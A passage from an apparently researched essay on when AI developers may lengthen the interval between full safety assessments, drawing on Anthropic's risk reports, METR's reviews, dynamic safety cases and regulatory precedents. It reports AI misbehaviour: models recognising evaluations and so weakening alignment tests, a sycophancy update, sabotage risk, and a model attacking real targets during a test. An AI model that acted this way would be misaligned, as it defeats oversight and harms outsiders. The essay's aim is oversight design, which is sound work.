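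Two protections can also depend on one setting. A single mistake turned off both Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for its contractors and the records that could have shown the filters were off.

Different methods can also miss the same problem because the people who designed them had the same idea of what to look for. Before its sycophancy update, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and a monitor designed by the same staff might well not have checked for it either. Adding methods helps in such a case only if someone with a different idea of the danger designs one of them.

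Some pairs of methods have clearly different weaknesses. For example, monitoring is less affected by models recognising that they are being tested, while capability evaluations cover abilities that no customer has tried to use. Such a pair probably supports a longer interval than two behavioural test sets written by the same team.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest real example of such an argument, and METR has reviewed parts of several of them. Anthropic writes the reports to judge overall risk, not to ask for a longer interval, but it relies on each judgement until the next report.

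The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It concluded that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also argued that this judgement would apply to future models within a stated scope, so the report was partly a claim that some later models wouldn't need a new analysis. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic might be overconfident about its models' propensities and its monitoring, which are two of the main kinds of evidence a developer would use to justify waiting.

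In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment test results.

METR's next review shows that a conclusion can be right even if the evidence for it is poor. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research as very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, indicated that the model couldn't automate research.

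A developer who sought an extension in February based on that survey would have been right only by luck. An extension should depend on the evidence available when the developer grants it, because later evidence may not be reassuring.

#### The August 2026 report

The case about misalignment in the August report has eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four others:

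- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Its experience with training processes deliberately designed to be bad suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Its alignment assessment suggests that it is unlikely.

Anthropic thus rates two of the legs "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", but the conclusion "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the legs would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic can learn from earlier models only if its audits would have exposed serious misalignment in them, and its assessment of the current models presumably relies on similar audits. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken both the first and last legs.

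In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on a different part of the case, the limits on the models' abilities. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

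A case that depends on a model's limited ability holds only while that ability stays limited. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's first argument that its models won't commit serious sabotage can be fairly simple and rely heavily on what they can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to need some combination of internal restrictions, monitoring, capability tests and evidence about propensity. The models seem to be moving from the stage where the simple argument is enough to the stage where this further evidence is needed, and METR's doubts are about that evidence.

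The capability evidence can also be weak. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the report, says Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. When a model gets nearly every task right, the developer can't tell how far it is from a threshold and so can't calculate a safety margin.

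METR returned to this question in November with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. If Anthropic had used the August report to postpone its next assessment, it might have been relying on a margin that no longer existed.

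METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. An interval based on the older growth rate would be too long for judging when Anthropic's next models might reach a threshold.

### Safety cases that change after release

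A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its lines of evidence go out of date at different speeds, so a developer needs to know when one of them no longer holds.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to keep a safety case up to date, borrowing from the safety engineering of self-driving cars. The developer writes its claims in a form that software can check, and links each claim to its evidence and to the claims that depend on it. It also sets safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits chosen in advance. If a measurement crosses its limit, the software flags the claim and everything that relies on it, and staff revise those parts of the case.

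A developer might claim, for instance, that a model can't complete a difficult network attack, and the indicator could be the model's best score on a reference set of hacking tasks. If a new scaffold pushed that score over the limit, the software would flag the claim and any later claim that the model needs no stronger hacking filters. The developer wouldn't have to redo its work on biology.

In effect, this turns expiry conditions into automatic alarms, which makes them harder to overlook during a long interval. Cârlan and colleagues emphasise that the initial argument still has to be correct. Indicators also can't detect a problem that nobody thought to measure, so a dynamic safety case can miss the same problems as a static one.

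OpenAI could extend the safety cases it described in November 2026 past a model's release by adding indicators and an end date, so that a case approved at launch would expire unless renewed.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a newer method for calculating how much confidence a whole safety case provides, using the way it breaks large claims into smaller ones. Developers can use a method like this to find the weakest part of their case. But its inputs still rely partly on expert judgement, and for AI there is little data to check them against.

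### Precedents from nuclear power and medical devices

US nuclear regulators have let operators lengthen test intervals on roughly this kind of evidence. Operators must periodically pressurise a reactor's containment building and measure how much it leaks. They used to do this three times every ten years. In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed a ten-year interval for plants that had passed two such tests in a row, and later allowed up to 15 years.

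The main reason for the longer interval was that operators also test individual seals and valves. The Commission's study of containment testing, *NUREG-1493*, found that these smaller tests catch more than 95% of potential leaks. The Commission therefore had a good idea of how little the full containment test added, and the smaller tests continued during the longer interval.

For other changes to test schedules, the Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* treats an increase in the yearly chance of reactor core damage as very small if it is less than one in a million. Even when the calculated increase is that small, the operator also has to keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and monitor the results of the change.

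AI developers can copy the form of this argument, but not the numbers. Reactor operators had decades of records from similar buildings, and leaks don't behave differently during a test. No AI developer has shown that its light checks catch 95% of what a full assessment would find. A developer could estimate its own percentage by recording which problems each full assessment finds that the light checks missed, but it would need many assessments to get a useful figure.

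The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a different precedent. When the maker of a medical device applies for approval, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

1. A description of the changes it expects to make.
2. The method it will use to develop, test and introduce each change, including the standard that the changed device must meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

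If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application. The FDA's 2024 guidance applies this approach to devices that use AI.

The maker doesn't need new approval but still has to test every change. An AI developer could do the same for routine changes, such as editing a system prompt or moving a model to a new type of chip. The full assessment would list these changes and the light check each must pass. A listed change that passed its check wouldn't end the interval, but any change not on the list would count as a trigger. The stated scope of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report worked a little like this for future models, but Anthropic wrote the scope itself and no regulator had to authorise it.

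### How to grant an extension

An extension is permission to go past the normal interval without a full assessment. These eight conditions combine the lessons above, and a developer should have to meet all of them, because a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. For example, a wide margin on hacking doesn't show whether the filters are on.

1. The configuration hasn't changed since the last full assessment. The developer compares the weights, numerical precision, system prompt, tools, filters and token limits with the recorded version, and uses change-detection tests for any part that another company runs. Changes on a pre-approved list are allowed if they passed their checks.
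2. The safety margin is wide enough for the whole of the longer interval. The calculation uses the upper end of the estimate of the model's ability and the fastest plausible gains from better elicitation.
3. The developer has measured how often its methods catch planted faults, in the current product, and uses the pessimistic end of each range.
4. The methods have different blind spots. The developer runs them all on the same planted faults, looks at the ones that every method missed, and calculates the interval from that joint miss rate. If those faults have something in common, it adds a method aimed at them.
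5. Written expiry conditions end the extension automatically. Each condition has a number or a clear event attached, and a named person checks it. If a condition only "prompts a review", somebody can decide to carry on.
6. The developer can withdraw or restrict the model quickly, and has rehearsed doing so. This rules out extensions for published weights.
7. An outside reviewer sees the evidence before the extension begins and can publish a conclusion, including whether any redacted information was important to it.
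8. There is a maximum interval, whatever the calculation shows. Twice the normal interval, and never more than a year, would be a sensible limit. The developer can't grant a second extension until it has done a full assessment.

The developer should set the pass marks for the second, third and fourth conditions before it sees the results. Light checks and monitoring continue during the longer interval. Legal requirements still apply, so a company following the EU code would have to update the report on its most capable models every six months unless an exemption applied.

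The maximum in the last condition is a judgement, included because the calculation leaves out anything nobody has thought of. If the case for waiting turns out to be wrong, a developer that doubled the interval will have skipped one assessment. A year is already a long time in this field. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers even the month between a report's coverage date and its publication long at the current pace.

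#### A model that qualifies

Suppose a small model translates and summarises documents. Only its developer hosts it, and it has no tools for running code. The developer wants to wait twelve months between evaluations instead of the normal six.

The weights, prompt and filters match the last full assessment. The model's time horizon is 15 minutes and the developer considers eight hours dangerous, so the margin is five doublings. The developer subtracts 1.2 doublings for measurement error and another 2.6 in case a much larger token budget increases the time horizon sixfold, which leaves 1.2. If better elicitation adds at most one doubling a year, and testing and responding take two months, the interval is just over twelve months.

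The developer then plants 40 faults. Its continuous methods together miss four, or 10%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 24%. With the fault rate and risk limit from the earlier example, a twelve-month interval requires a miss rate of at most 25%, so the developer narrowly meets the requirement. Three of the four missed faults appeared only in languages that the monitor handles badly, so the developer adds a weekly light check in those languages.

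The developer can switch the model off within an hour. The extension ends if anyone adds a tool, if a new method improves the reference score by more than half a doubling, or if medical or laboratory documents exceed 1% of use. An outside reviewer agrees, and the developer grants the twelve-month interval. With only 20 planted faults and two misses, the range for the miss rate would have extended to about 32%, and the longest interval would have been a little over nine months.

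#### A model that doesn't

Suppose instead that Anthropic had considered a twelve-month interval for Claude Mythos 5 on 15 July 2026, the date its August report covers. Some of the conditions would have been easy to meet. The model was about a month old and available only by invitation, so Anthropic could have withdrawn it quickly.

The margin would have been too small, since METR thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research by then. The extension would also have failed because its evidence had shared blind spots. Release tests, direct questions about attacking outsiders and a monitor that read the model's reasoning could all have looked reassuring while missing the same fault.

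Ten days later, Mythos 5 began attacking real targets during AISI's test. A well-written expiry condition would have ended the extension then, but only after the behaviour had affected people outside the test.

### Objections to extensions

Decisions to extend the interval are prone to self-serving judgement, because the company that wants to wait also chooses the planted faults, estimates the fault rate and decides how much risk is acceptable. A slightly optimistic choice at each step can add months. In the translation model example, assuming a fault rate of 1% a month instead of 2% would have doubled the permitted interval.

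Fixing the pass marks in advance limits this, as do the maximum interval and outside review. METR's reviewers noticed the miscounted survey answer and told readers that the evidence in the February report was inadequate. But the terms of the review must let the public learn the result. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's October review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. In November, to avoid helping other developers, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, although METR could disclose this. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important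 to its conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that it's hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months. She proposes that outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it.

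If she is right about the most advanced models, no procedure can justify a longer interval for them at present. The eight conditions lead to the same conclusion, because such a model would probably fail the condition on margin or the one on measured detection. Her argument applies less to the translation model, which is far too weak to take control of anything and whose likely faults are easier to plant and count.

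The opposite complaint is that fixed dates lead to rushed tests. Anthropic extended its interval from three months to six in 2024 for this reason, and a maximum interval could cause the same problem.

A developer can reduce the pressure by setting a date for starting the assessment as well as one for finishing it. If a full assessment takes two months, work should begin at least two months before the interval ends. If the testers still need more time, the developer can allow a short grace period, perhaps four weeks, provided it doesn't change the model or add customers in the meantime. Anthropic's three-day overrun would have fitted within such a period without any change to the interval. If the assessment isn't complete when the grace period ends, the developer should publish the results it has, say which tests are missing and restrict the model's riskiest uses until the testers finish.
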